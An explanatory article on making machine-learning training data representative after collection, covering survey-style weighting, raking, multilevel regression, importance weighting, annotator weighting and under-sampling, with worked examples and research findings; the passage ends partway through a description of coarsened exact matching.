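# Making training data representative after collection: weighting, under-sampling and synthetic minority data

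## What it means for training data to be representative

A machine-learning model learns from examples, called its training data. A model that sorts texts learns from texts that people have already labelled with the right answer, and a language model learns which words tend to follow which from large quantities of writing. Both work best on material that resembles their training data. Developers usually collect data from the sources available to them, such as hospitals that agree to share medical records or websites that permit copying, rather than trying to cover a whole population as a census does. As a result, some kinds of people have far more records in the data than others. By the time anyone notices, collecting more data may be too expensive or impossible, so developers have to work with the records they have.

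The target population is the people or texts on which the developer wants the trained model to work. A group is a part of that population whose members share a characteristic, such as an age band or a dialect. A cell is one combination of the characteristics the developer is adjusting for. If the developer adjusts for sex and age together, women aged 18 to 29 form a cell. A cell can also combine a group with a label, as in "texts from group B with a positive label". A group's share is the fraction of the population or dataset that belongs to it, and its share of the dataset may differ from its share of the population.

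Suppose a developer has collected 1,000 texts, 900 by writers from group A and 100 by writers from group B, and wants a model for a population that is 70% A and 30% B. Group B is then 10% of the data but 30% of the population. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) opens with a hypothetical example in the same proportions, in which a model of health risk is trained on records from academic medical centres, where a minority group is 10% of patients, and is then used in a region where that group is 30%.

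### Representative and balanced

The developer could aim for a representative dataset or a balanced one. A representative dataset has the same group shares as the target population, which for 1,000 texts means 700 from A and 300 from B. A balanced dataset has equal counts in every group or cell, which here means 500 texts from each group. Making the example representative triples group B's share, while balancing it multiplies that share by five. A dataset can be both only if the groups are equally large in the population.

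Many writers use "representative" more loosely than this. *Predictive Representativity* (2025), a paper on skin cancer detection, notes that researchers still do not agree on a formal definition. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the word back to nineteenth-century arguments about sampling and points out that "representation bias" now covers two problems. A sample can be out of proportion to the population, or a group can be too small for a model to learn much about it, even when its share is right. Matching the population fixes only the first problem. If group B were 1% of the population, a representative set of 1,000 texts would contain only ten of its texts.

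Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, compare "reflection", which is representativeness in the sense used here, with "coverage", which means including the full variety of the population without regard to proportions. Coverage pushes a dataset towards equal counts but does not require them. From about 156,000 Californian census records, they drew samples one-fifth that size and trained models to predict income. A sample that mirrored the population by age, sex and race gave a mean squared error of 0.7915, almost identical to the 0.7912 from the full data. A sample that favoured people with few close neighbours in the data gave a higher error, 0.8321, but their measure of the difference in predicted income between White and Native American residents fell from 0.24 to 0.16, where zero means no difference. Native Americans made up 0.9%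 of the records. The more varied sample therefore narrowed the gap between groups but reduced overall accuracy, so which sample is better depends on what the model is for.

Judging whether a dataset is representative also requires information from outside it. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. If the groups in the example are age bands, a census can supply the 70% and 30% figures. It is much harder to determine what share of a chatbot's future users will write in a given dialect.

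Developers can correct training data after collection in three ways. Post-stratification keeps every record but weights it, so that records from under-represented cells count for more. Raking, a related method, is used when the developer knows only the totals for each characteristic separately. Under-sampling discards records from over-represented groups, and synthesis adds artificial records for under-represented ones.

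### Three faults in a dataset

All three corrections start from group counts, and wrong counts are only one of the things that can be the matter with a dataset.

Asiaee and Aryan give the case of wrong counts a precise form, which they call subpopulation shift. Within each group, the texts and their correct answers follow the same distribution in the training data as in the target population, and only the group shares differ. The 100 texts from group B are then perfectly good examples of group B, and there are simply too few of them. Under this assumption a model's error in the population is the average of its errors on the two groups, weighted by population share:

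$$R_{\text{population}} = 0.7\,R_A + 0.3\,R_B$$

Ordinary training on the raw 1,000 texts minimises $0.9\,R_A + 0.1\,R_B$ instead, so mistakes on group B count a third as much as they will once the model is in use.

A second possibility is that the dataset contains unusual members of a group. Perhaps all 100 of group B's texts came from one student forum. Raising their share to 30% would triple those students' influence, but the group's older writers would still be missing. In *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys*, Soler found a similar problem in the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. Its weights match the adult population as a whole on sex, age, race, education and more, but groups within the survey differed from outside figures. Men were 53% of its blood donors, against 46% in figures from America's Blood Centers. Black respondents were 13.5% of its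 crime victims, against 26% in FBI data. When Soler reweighted the survey's federal employees to match official records of the federal workforce, the Democratic share of their vote rose from 48% to 57%.

Finally, words may relate to the outcome differently in different groups. For example, writers in group A might use "sick" for illness while writers in group B use it as praise. A model that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and attaches only one meaning to the word, will then misread some reviews from at least one group, even if the training data contains typical texts from both groups in the right proportions. The same problem arises if the labellers held group B to a different standard.

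Group counts can reveal only whether groups have the wrong shares of the data. A dataset could have the right counts, with 700 texts from A and 300 from B, even if all 300 came from the student forum and half of them were mislabelled.

### Where group labels come from

Counting the people in each group requires knowing who belongs to it. Sometimes people state this themselves on a form or in a profile, but text copied from the web usually lacks this information. When asked, some people skip the question or find that no category fits them, and others may answer wrongly. Soler suspects that the surplus of male blood donors arose partly because men overreport giving blood, in which case some of the men counted as donors were not donors.

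The alternative is to infer the group from other information in the record, such as a name or writing style. How well this works varies widely. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict group membership from the other information in well-known datasets. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.998 for predicting gender from chest X-rays and 0.69 for predicting race in Compas, a dataset about criminal reoffending. These classifiers learned from true group labels, which a developer with unlabelled text does not have.

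Errors in inferring group membership distort the smaller group most. Suppose a tool wrongly assigns 5% of group A's texts to B and 20% of group B's texts to A. In the running example, 45 texts move from A to B and 20 move the other way. The developer counts 125 texts from group B, which seems close to the true 100, but 45 of them (36%) are by writers from group A. A tool that works from the words themselves will also most readily recognise the members of group B who write most distinctively, so a dataset built on its labels will over-represent them within group B.

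The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of some of the most important group labels. Its "special categories" of personal data include racial or ethnic origin, religious belief, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Yet Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the training and test data of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to be "sufficiently representative", and requires providers to look for harmful biases and correct them. To check for racial bias, a provider would probably need data on people's race, which the GDPR restricts.

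The Act originally met this difficulty with an exception for the providers of high-risk systems alone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and inserted a broader Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Article 4a also covers the organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For these additional users it is a permission and creates no duty to look for bias. All of them may use special-category data only where detecting and correcting bias strictly requires it, and only under six conditions:

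- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively;
- technical limits on re-use and up-to-date security measures, including pseudonymisation, protect the data;
- only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls;
- no other party receives the data or gains access to them;
- the user deletes the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
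- the user's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not serve.

Providers can already rely on Article 4a, so that they can prepare, but the requirement that data be representative applies only from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The German news site netzpolitik.org reported under the heading *Digitaler Omnibus* that separate amendments to the GDPR were still a proposal in November 2026.

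### Measuring results by group

Developers check whether a correction has helped by measuring the model's performance on a test set, which is a set of records kept out of training for which they know the right answers. Suppose the model's task is to flag complaints, and the test set holds 700 texts from group A and 300 from group B. In each group, one in five texts is a complaint.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
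|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints flagged (true positives) | 112 | 30 | 142 |
| Complaints missed (false negatives) | 28 | 30 | 58 |
| Other texts flagged (false positives) | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Other texts left alone (true negatives) | 532 | 228 | 760 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 86% | 90.2% |
| Share of complaints found | 80% | 50% | 71% |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

Accuracy is the fraction of all texts that the model classifies correctly. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group for which the model does worst, here 86%. F1 is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. It ignores true negatives, so a model cannot get a high F1 merely by leaving most texts unflagged. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of actual complaints that the model finds, here 80% minus 50%, or 30 percentage points.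 The gap in accuracy is only 6 points, because most texts are not complaints and the model handles those well in both groups.

The make-up of the test set matters as much as the choice of measure. This model finds 71% of complaints in a population that is 70% A. The same model would appear to find 77% on a test set with the raw 90% and 10% shares, and 65% on a balanced one. A developer who balances the data before splitting off the test set therefore measures performance on a different mix of people from the real population. Wadekar and Reiter (2024), in *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data*, studied this problem with an American survey on drug use. In one simulation they treated 116,761 respondents as an entire population, so that they could know a model's true performance, and drew samples in which the over-65s were 25% of the records instead of about 9%. They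 concluded that unweighted test scores can misstate performance in the population, and that weighting the test records appropriately adjusts for the sampling. This held even when they had altered the training data to balance the outcomes.

Even a representative test set yields an average across groups, and the 71% average describes neither group. Results should therefore be reported separately for each group, which requires enough test records from each. If the developer in the running example set aside a fifth of the original texts for testing, only 20 would come from group B. About four of those would be complaints, so missing one would lower the share of complaints found in that group by 25 percentage points.

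Ceccon and colleagues tested how much group counts matter by removing members of disadvantaged groups from the training data of seven datasets. In separate tests, they changed some of those groups' positive labels to negative. They left the test data unaltered in both cases. Removing 80% of a group never moved the average equal opportunity gap by more than about 3 points. In Adult, a census dataset for predicting who earns over $50,000, removing 80% of the women raised the gap between men and women from 8 points to 9, and the gap reached 21 only when the training data contained no women. Mislabelling one in five high-earning women also produced a gap of 21 points.

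This seems to conflict with the older view, stated strongly in *Representation Matters* (2021), that representation in the data is fundamental to models that work for everyone. Asiaee and Aryan's theory suggests how both could be right. If the same rule is best for both groups, having the groups in the wrong proportions does not keep the model from learning it, and the raw data work as well as any corrected version. The proportions matter when the groups need different rules. Ceccon and colleagues worked with tables and medical images, and their result may not carry over to text, where groups may use the same words differently.

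## Weighting records to match a population

Post-stratification comes from survey research. Pollsters routinely get too many respondents of one kind and too few of another, so they weight the answers when they calculate an average.

Suppose the developer wants to know the average of some quantity $y$ in the target population, such as the share of texts that mention money. The population average is the average of the cells, each counted by its population share $P_s$. The sample of $n$ records has a share $S_s$ in cell $s$, which makes $nS_s$ records. Using their mean as the estimate for the cell gives

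$$\bar y = \sum_s P_s \cdot \frac{1}{nS_s}\sum_{i \in s} y_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{P_{s(i)}}{S_{s(i)}}\, y_i$$

where $s(i)$ is the cell of record $i$. Each record therefore has a weight of $P_s/S_s$, its cell's population share divided by its sample share. In the running example that is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, for a text from group A and 0.3/0.1, or 3, for a text from group B. If 10% of A's texts and 40% of B's mention money, the raw sample gives 13% and the weighted sample gives 19%, the figure for a population that is 70% A.

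The weights depend only on a record's cell, not on $y$, so the same set can be used for any number of questions. In their paper on *balance*, Meta's open-source weighting software, Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) count this among the main advantages of weighting.

### What weighting costs

Weighting discards nothing, but it makes averages less precise. If $y$ varies equally in every cell, with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of a weighted average is $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. An ordinary average of $m$ records has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, named after the statistician Leslie Kish:

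$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The weights in the running example add up to 1,000, since A's texts count as 700 and B's as 300. Their squares add up to $900 \times 0.605 + 100 \times 9$, or about 1,444. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000,000/1,444, or about 692. The weighted average of the 1,000 texts is only about as precise as an unweighted average of 692, because 100 texts now supply 30% of the average and anything peculiar about them counts three times.

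Weighting the groups to equal influence would require weights of 0.56 and 5, and would reduce the effective sample size more, to 360. In either case, the developer learns nothing new about group B, because its average is still calculated from the same 100 texts.

### What weighting assumes

A weight of 3 makes each sampled text from group B stand in for two more that nobody collected. This works only if the sampled members of a cell resemble the unsampled ones. Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman (2021), in *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data*, call this assumption "missing at random within cells", meaning that a cell's respondents have, in expectation, the same average as the whole cell. They also assume that every cell has some chance of appearing in the sample.

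According to the section *Non-probability samples* of the social-research textbook *Bit by Bit*, weighting would correct the estimates for every question if everyone in a cell were equally likely to take part. A weaker condition is enough for a single question, namely that taking part is unrelated to the answer within each cell. Even the weaker condition can fail. People who volunteer are more likely to agree to a survey, so surveys overestimate volunteering, and weighting by age or sex does not help because volunteers are over-represented within every cell.

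A famous polling failure had a similar cause. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* polled 10 million Americans, received about 2.4 million replies and predicted that Alf Landon would defeat Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt won easily. The magazine had drawn names from its own readers and from telephone and club lists, which missed many poorer voters. But Sarig and colleagues cite research that attributes most of the error to who replied, because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to return the form. They also point out that weighting cannot represent people who had no chance of being included; for example, no set of weights will make a survey of the United States represent Canada.

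Group B's texts from a single student forum, the case described earlier, break the assumption in the same way.

### Raking

Post-stratification requires the population share of every combination of characteristics, but raking needs only the totals for each characteristic, such as 30% in group B and 40% under 30. Raking scales the weights to match the totals for the first characteristic, then scales them again to match the second. It repeats these steps because the second adjustment slightly disturbs the first match.

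Suppose the 1,000 texts are split by age as shown in the first column of figures below. The targets are 700 texts from A and 300 from B, with 400 by writers under 30 and 600 by older writers. In round 1 the developer multiplies every A cell by 700/900 and every B cell by 300/100. The under-30 cells then add up to 629, so the developer multiplies them by 400/629 and the cells for older writers by 600/371. In round 2 the developer repeats both steps with the new figures.

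| | Sample | Round 1, group | Round 1, age | Round 2, group | Round 2, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, under 30 | 500 | 389 | 247 | 231 | 223 |
| A, 30 and over | 400 | 311 | 503 | 469 | 481 |
| B, under 30 | 80 | 240 | 153 | 183 | 177 |
| B, 30 and over | 20 | 60 | 97 | 117 | 119 |
| Total A | 900 | 700 | 750 | 700 | 703 |
| Total B | 100 | 300 | 250 | 300 | 297 |
| Total under 30 | 580 | 629 | 400 | 414 | 400 |
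| Total 30 and over | 420 | 371 | 600 | 586 | 600 |

(Each figure is rounded separately, so some columns appear to be out by one.)

After one round the group totals are off by 50 texts, and after two by about 3. With more rounds, the cell counts settle at about 221, 479, 179 and 121. Dividing each by its original count gives the weights, which range from 0.44 for the younger writers in A to 6.05 for the older writers in B. The effective sample size falls to about 554.

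Raking multiplies whole rows and columns, so it cannot change the association between group and age in the sample, as measured by the odds ratio $(500 \times 20)/(400 \times 80)$. Group B skews young in the sample, so it still skews young after raking, with 179 younger writers and 121 older ones. The real population might have 90 younger and 210 older. Both sets of counts match the known totals exactly, so the developer could not detect the mistake from the totals.

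This probably mattered in the 2016 US presidential election, when many state polls pointed to the wrong winner, especially in the Upper Midwest. One leading explanation, discussed by Ben-Michael and colleagues, is that pollsters failed to adjust for the combination of race, education and region. A poll can have the right shares of white respondents, people without degrees and Midwesterners, and still have too few white Midwesterners without degrees.

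### Too many cells

Finer cells make the central assumption more believable, because the people in each cell are more alike. Women aged 18 to 29 with degrees who live in Alaska, for example, are more alike than Alaskans in general. But every added characteristic multiplies the number of cells, so the same records are spread more thinly.

Ben-Michael and colleagues sorted the 2,062 respondents to an October 2016 Pew Research Center poll into cells using up to eight characteristics, including education, income, religion and party. With education alone, every cell had at least one respondent. With all eight, there were 12,347 possible cells, and those with any respondents covered less than a quarter of the population. A cell's weight is its population share divided by its sample share, so an empty cell's weight would require division by zero. The weight of a nearly empty cell can be very large.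 For example, if a single record in a sample of 1,000 stands for 2% of the population, its weight is 20.

The simplest response is trimming, or capping the weights. If the developer in the raking example caps them at 4, the effective sample size rises from 554 to about 661. But the 20 texts by older writers in B then count as 80 instead of 121, and group B's share of the total weight falls from 30% to 27%. Trimming therefore improves precision but leaves some of the original imbalance in place. Another response is to merge neighbouring cells, such as two age bands, until each has enough records, but the weights then no longer correct for differences between the merged cells.

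Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, keeps the fine cells and borrows information across them. The analyst first fits a regression that predicts the outcome from the characteristics, using all the records. The estimate for each cell is then a compromise between the cell's own average and the regression's prediction. In a simple version it is

$$\hat y_s = \frac{n_s}{n_s + k}\,\bar y_s + \frac{k}{n_s + k}\,m_s$$

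where $n_s$ is the number of records in the cell, $\bar y_s$ their average and $m_s$ the prediction. The constant $k$ is larger when records vary a lot within cells and cells stay close to their predictions. With $k = 20$, a cell with five records gets 20% of its estimate from its own average, and an empty cell relies on the prediction entirely. Finally the analyst averages the estimates over all cells, using their population shares.

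*Bit by Bit* describes how Wei Wang and colleagues used multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) to estimate support for Barack Obama in the 2012 US election from a sample of Xbox users. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers predicted a strong win for Mitt Romney. The researchers divided voters into 176,256 cells, many of them almost empty despite 345,858 participants. Their adjusted estimates were closer to the result than an aggregate of conventional polls. Elections are a favourable case, though, because pollsters have studied them for almost a century and party identification, one of the characteristics that defined the cells, predicts votes well.

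MRP has a practical drawback for training data because it estimates one outcome and produces no weights to attach to the records. Ben-Michael and colleagues designed multilevel calibration weighting partly for this reason. It matches the population totals for each characteristic exactly, as raking does, and matches combinations of characteristics as closely as the data allow, giving priority to simpler combinations. In their re-analysis of the 2016 poll, it brought the combinations much closer to the population than raking did.

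### Weights in a training loss

A model is trained by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the training records. Weights enter by multiplying each record's contribution:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\, \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the model's prediction for record $i$, $y_i$ is the right answer and $\ell$ is the loss on that record. With weights of 0.78 for group A and 3 for group B, the two groups count towards the loss in proportion to their population shares. A mistake on a text from group B now has nearly four times as much influence on the parameters as the same mistake on a text from group A. Machine-learning researchers usually call this importance weighting.

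The developer could instead leave the loss unchanged and show the model texts from group B more often. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that the two methods are equivalent if every training step uses the whole dataset, but in practice each step uses a small random batch. If the developer weights the loss and draws batches of ten texts at the raw shares, about 35% of batches contain nothing from group B, and a B text has a large effect when it does appear. If the developer instead draws group B 30% of the time, only about 3% of batches lack it. The average step is the same, but the steps vary less.

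Li and colleagues saw this when they trained translation models on 56 million English–Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English–Romanian ones. Sampling Romanian more often cut the variance in the size of the training steps from 2.25 to 0.62, and the model learned faster, though both methods eventually reached the same loss on held-out text. When they paired Romanian with French, heavy oversampling made the model overfit, memorising the small Romanian set while it was still improving on French. They therefore oversampled languages with little data at first and returned to the raw proportions later. In a test with eight languages, this raised scores on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, by 3.1 points for the languages with the least data and lowered them by 0.2 points for those with the most, compared with using the raw proportions throughout.

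### Why the effect can fade

A simple model cannot get every training record right, so it must accept errors on some records to reduce errors on others. Weights change which errors it accepts. A large neural network can often get every record right, in which case the weights may make no difference.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weightings gave results indistinguishable from no weighting. Changing the weights altered the predictions about as little as changing the random starting point. On average, 82% of the differently weighted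 models agreed on a test image, against 78% of models that differed only in their starting point. The effect of the weights still faded when Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training images, because the network could memorise those too.

Their explanation builds on earlier proofs about linear models. Once a network classifies every training record correctly, it can keep lowering the usual classification loss by making all its scores more extreme. The loss on a correctly classified record is then roughly $e^{-m}$, where $m$, the margin, measures how far the record lies on the right side of the boundary. Multiplying the loss by 3 is the same as reducing the margin by $\ln 3$, about 1.1:

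$$3e^{-m} = e^{-(m - 1.1)}$$

That matters when margins are around 2 but hardly at all once they have grown to 100. The boundary's final position depends on where the nearest records lie, not on their weights.

Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation restored some of the weights' effect. It penalises large parameters, which stops the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, imposes no such penalty and did not help. But with L2 regularisation, the strength of the correction depends on a setting unrelated to population shares, and they saw no principled way to choose it. Removing records from one class, by contrast, clearly changed the predictions.

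These experiments weighted classes rather than groups of people, and most ran far longer than ordinary training. Byrd and Lipton also tested BERT, a language model released in 2018, on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers usually train BERT on such a task for three or four passes through the data, but results with the most extreme weightings took over 100 passes to settle. Weights may therefore still affect a text classifier considerably when it is trained for the usual time.

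Later work has mostly confirmed the finding and explained it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed a formal theory of it in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the test on the same collection of photographs and again found that weighting had an early effect, which faded and which L2 regularisation partly restored.

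In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied training before the effect of weighting fades. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights, it improved on all three distinctions together and had learned them by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the network learns stronger patterns in the training labels first, and differences between common classes are stronger than differences between rare ones by a factor of about $\sqrt{R}$ when common classes are $R$ times as large. Weights make the learning speeds roughly equal. Training eventually reaches the same result with or without weights, so weighting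 benefits developers who stop early.

Stopping early is not the only way to keep the weights working. Many developers take a large finished network and retrain only its last layer on a small, carefully chosen dataset. That layer often has too few parameters to fit the data perfectly. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, found that weights do work there, but that the ordinary ones are too weak. Let $\pi$ be the smaller class's share and $\delta$ the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of records. For idealised data and a squared-error loss, the weight on the smaller class that gives both classes the same error rate is

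$$\rho = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}$$

The first term is the usual ratio of shares. If the smaller class is 20% of the data and there are five records per input, the usual weight is 4 and the formula gives 7. When $\delta$ reaches $2\pi$, no finite weight can equalise the errors. In tests on photographs of celebrities, larger weights were also needed when there were fewer records. The formula is designed to equalise error rates rather than match a population, so a developer should decide which goal they want before using it in place of $P_s/S_s$.

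### Weighting Twitter users by inferred demographics

So far the group labels have been correct. *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) tests weighting when software has to guess them. It uses the language of local Twitter users to predict four measures for US counties: deaths from heart disease, deaths from suicide, average life satisfaction, and the share of adults in poor or fair health. The data covered 6.06 million users in 2,041 counties, with at least 100 users in each county.

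Twitter users are younger and more educated than the population, so the researchers weighted them to match census figures for each county. They used models to estimate each user's age, gender, income and education from their posts, and set the weights by comparing these estimates with the census. They then averaged the users' word frequencies with those weights, summarised the words as 2,000 topics, and trained a regression to predict each health measure from the topics. The weights therefore changed the model's inputs, not its loss. The researchers scored the predictions by their correlation with actual values in counties held out of training; a score of 1 is perfect.

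Without weighting, the correlation averaged .640 over the four measures. Weighting by age alone lowered it to .487, and by income alone to .599. Weighting by gender barely changed it, at .641, and weighting by education raised it slightly, to .648. Every combination of characteristics lowered it. The researchers combined characteristics by raking or by "naive" post-stratification, which estimates each cell's population share by multiplying the shares for the separate characteristics, as if they were unrelated.

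| Weighted by | Naive post-stratification | Raking |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | .514 | .473 |
| Income and education | .600 | .591 |
| All four | .627 | .541 |

Giorgi and colleagues traced the damage to two causes. One was that the demographic estimates had shrunk towards the average. When a model has little information about someone's income, it minimises its error by guessing near the average, and this model's estimates correlated only .41 with true income. As a result, too few users were classed as rich or poor, and those few received very large weights. The age estimates were distorted as well. The estimated median age averaged 22 across the counties, while Pew's surveys of Twitter users implied about 29.

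The other cause was sparse cells. Age and income each had ten or more bands, and some counties had barely 100 users to divide among them. Gender and education had two bands each, which fits the finding that weighting on them did the least harm.

The researchers then made three corrections. The first, estimator redistribution, adjusted the demographic estimates until the national share of users in each band matched Pew's figures for Twitter. This raised the result for weighting by age to .587 and for weighting by income to .625, both still below the unweighted result. The second, adaptive binning, merged neighbouring bands in each county until every band had a minimum number of users. With a minimum of 50, weighting by income reached .674.

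The third repair, informed smoothing, mixed some imaginary users with census proportions into each county's sample. If $N_s$ of a county's $N$ users fall in a band whose census share is $P_s$, the smoothed sample share is

$$\hat S_s = \frac{N_s + kP_s}{N + k}$$

For example, if a county has 100 users and one of them is in a band that holds 10% of the population, that user's plain weight is 10. With $k = 10$, the smoothed share is 2/110 and the weight falls to 5.5. As $k$ grows, all weights approach 1 and the correction disappears.

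With all three repairs, weighting by income raised the average correlation to .677, and weighting by both income and education raised it to .676. Most of the gain came from life satisfaction, which rose from .445 to .542, while the other three measures gained between .012 and .032. Giorgi and colleagues chose the characteristics and settings that scored best on the same counties they report, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on new data. The harm from the standard methods appeared before any tuning, so it is harder to attribute to those choices.

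An earlier study, *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (Wang, Hale and colleagues, 2019), had more encouraging results. It inferred the age and gender of European Twitter users from their names, biographies and profile pictures, then used multilevel regression to estimate how likely people of each kind were to be on Twitter. This gave better estimates of regional populations than uncorrected counts. The researchers avoided using the tweets themselves, partly so that errors in the demographic labels would not be tied to the language that others might later study. Their task was also different, because weighting directly addresses how many people of each kind are missing, whereas Giorgi and colleagues also needed the reweighted words to be more informative about health.

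### Weighting the people who label the data

The people who label the texts, called annotators, can also be unrepresentative of the population. Readers may disagree about whether a tweet is offensive, and if most annotators come from one group, the model learns that group's judgement. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies post-stratification to this problem. Its method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), gives each annotation the weight $P_s/S_s$, where the shares now refer to kinds of annotator. It then multiplies all the weights by a convenient constant, rounds them to whole numbers and copies each annotation until it appears that many times.

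The constant matters because the weights are rounded. In the running example, weights of 0.78 and 3 would round to 1 and 3, making group B 25% of the data. Multiplying both weights by 9/7 first gives 1 and 3.86. The second rounds to 4, so group B makes up 30.8% of the data, much closer to the target of 30%.

Eckman and colleagues tested the method by simulation. They began with 3,000 tweets that real people had labelled for offensive language and hate speech, and recorded what fraction of 12 annotators had said yes to each. They then imagined a population of two equally common types. Type A was less likely than that fraction to say yes, and type B more likely, by an amount they varied from 5 to 30 percentage points. From these probabilities they drew annotations for four datasets:

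- a representative one, with six annotations of each tweet from type A and six from type B;
- an unbalanced one with six from A and three from B;
- an unbalanced one with nine from A and three from B;
- an adjusted one, which took the six and three and copied each B annotation once.

The weights in the adjusted dataset follow from the rule. Type A makes up half the population and two-thirds of the annotators, so its weight is 1/2 divided by 2/3, or 0.75. Type B makes up the other half of the population and one-third of the annotators, so its weight is 1.5. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives 1 and 2.

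They trained RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, on each dataset five times. Their main measure was the gap between the average probability the model gave to "offensive" and the average share of annotators who said so. For offensive language, this gap grew with the difference between the types when the data were unbalanced. With the adjusted data, it stayed about as small as with the representative data. F1 hardly differed between the four datasets, so F1 alone would not have revealed the larger gap or the effect of the adjustment.

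For hate speech, PAIR did not help on the full set of tweets, probably because annotators rarely labelled a tweet as hate speech, which left little to copy. It looked more promising on tweets that had divided the original annotators roughly evenly. The main measure is also lenient, since a model can score perfectly while rating some tweets far too high and others far too low. When Eckman and colleagues measured the gap tweet by tweet, the results followed the same pattern as F1. PAIR demonstrably corrected the overall rate at which the model calls tweets offensive, but there is much less evidence that it improved the model's predictions for individual tweets.

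The simulation was also built to satisfy the central assumption of weighting, because the two groups' labels differed only by annotator type and the weights matched the types exactly. With real annotators, a developer has to find out which characteristics affect the labels, collect truthful information about them and obtain population figures for the same characteristics. If the disagreement depends on something nobody recorded, such as political views, copying annotations by age and sex may not correct for it.

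## Under-sampling dominant groups

Under-sampling reaches the target shares by deleting records instead of weighting them. The developer in the running example keeps all 100 texts from group B. For those to make up 30% of the data, group A can have only about 233, so the developer picks 233 of A's 900 texts at random and deletes the rest. The new dataset is 70% A and 30% B, and it holds about a third of the original texts. Making the groups equal in size would leave 100 texts from each, or a fifth of the original texts.

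### What random deletion loses

With more cells the loss can be much greater, because the cell that is scarcest relative to its population share limits all the others. If cell $s$ has $n_s$ records and a population share of $P_s$, the largest representative subset has

$$n' = \min_s \frac{n_s}{P_s}$$

records. In the raking example, the sample had only 20 texts by older writers in group B, and raking put their population share at about 12.1%. A dataset in which 20 texts make up 12.1% can have only 165 texts in all. If a cell is empty, no representative subset exists.

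For estimating averages, weighting is clearly better than deletion. Deleting texts from group A doesn't make estimates for group B more precise, since B still has the same 100 texts, and it makes estimates for A less precise. Cutting A from 900 texts to 233 roughly doubles the margin of error of its average. An average for the whole population is then based on 333 texts, whereas weighting all 1,000 to the same shares gave an effective sample size of 692.

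Under-sampling can remove whole topics from the training data as well as make the model less precise. A topic that appears in three of A's 900 texts has a 41% chance of being absent from the 233 that are kept. Some of the deleted texts would also have helped the model with group B. If writers in both groups complain about late refunds in much the same words, A's texts about refunds are useful examples for both.

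The outcome also depends more on chance, because another random draw would keep different texts and might produce a noticeably different model. *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025), a survey of resampling methods, suggests bagging as a remedy, in which the developer trains several models on different random subsets and combines their predictions. Ten such models would together use about 95% of A's texts, but training them would take ten times as much computation as training one.

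### Matching on other characteristics

Random deletion corrects the number of texts from each group but leaves other differences between the groups. If most of group A's texts are about politics and most of group B's are about music, a model may learn to use subject as a proxy for group. Matching removes records so that the groups also become more alike in features such as subject.

Iacus, King and Porro (2012), in *Causal Inference without Balance Checking*, describe a version called coarsened exact matching. They developed it for studies that compare people who received some treatment with people who did not, but it works for any two groups. King, in *Matching without Balance Checking*, sets out the steps:

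1. Coarsen each characteristic into a few categories, for example by replacing years of education with grade school, high school, college and graduate school.
2. Sort the records into strata, each of which is one combination of categories.
3. Delete every stratum that lacks members of either group.
4. Restore the original values of the surviving records, and weight them to allow for the sizes of the strata.

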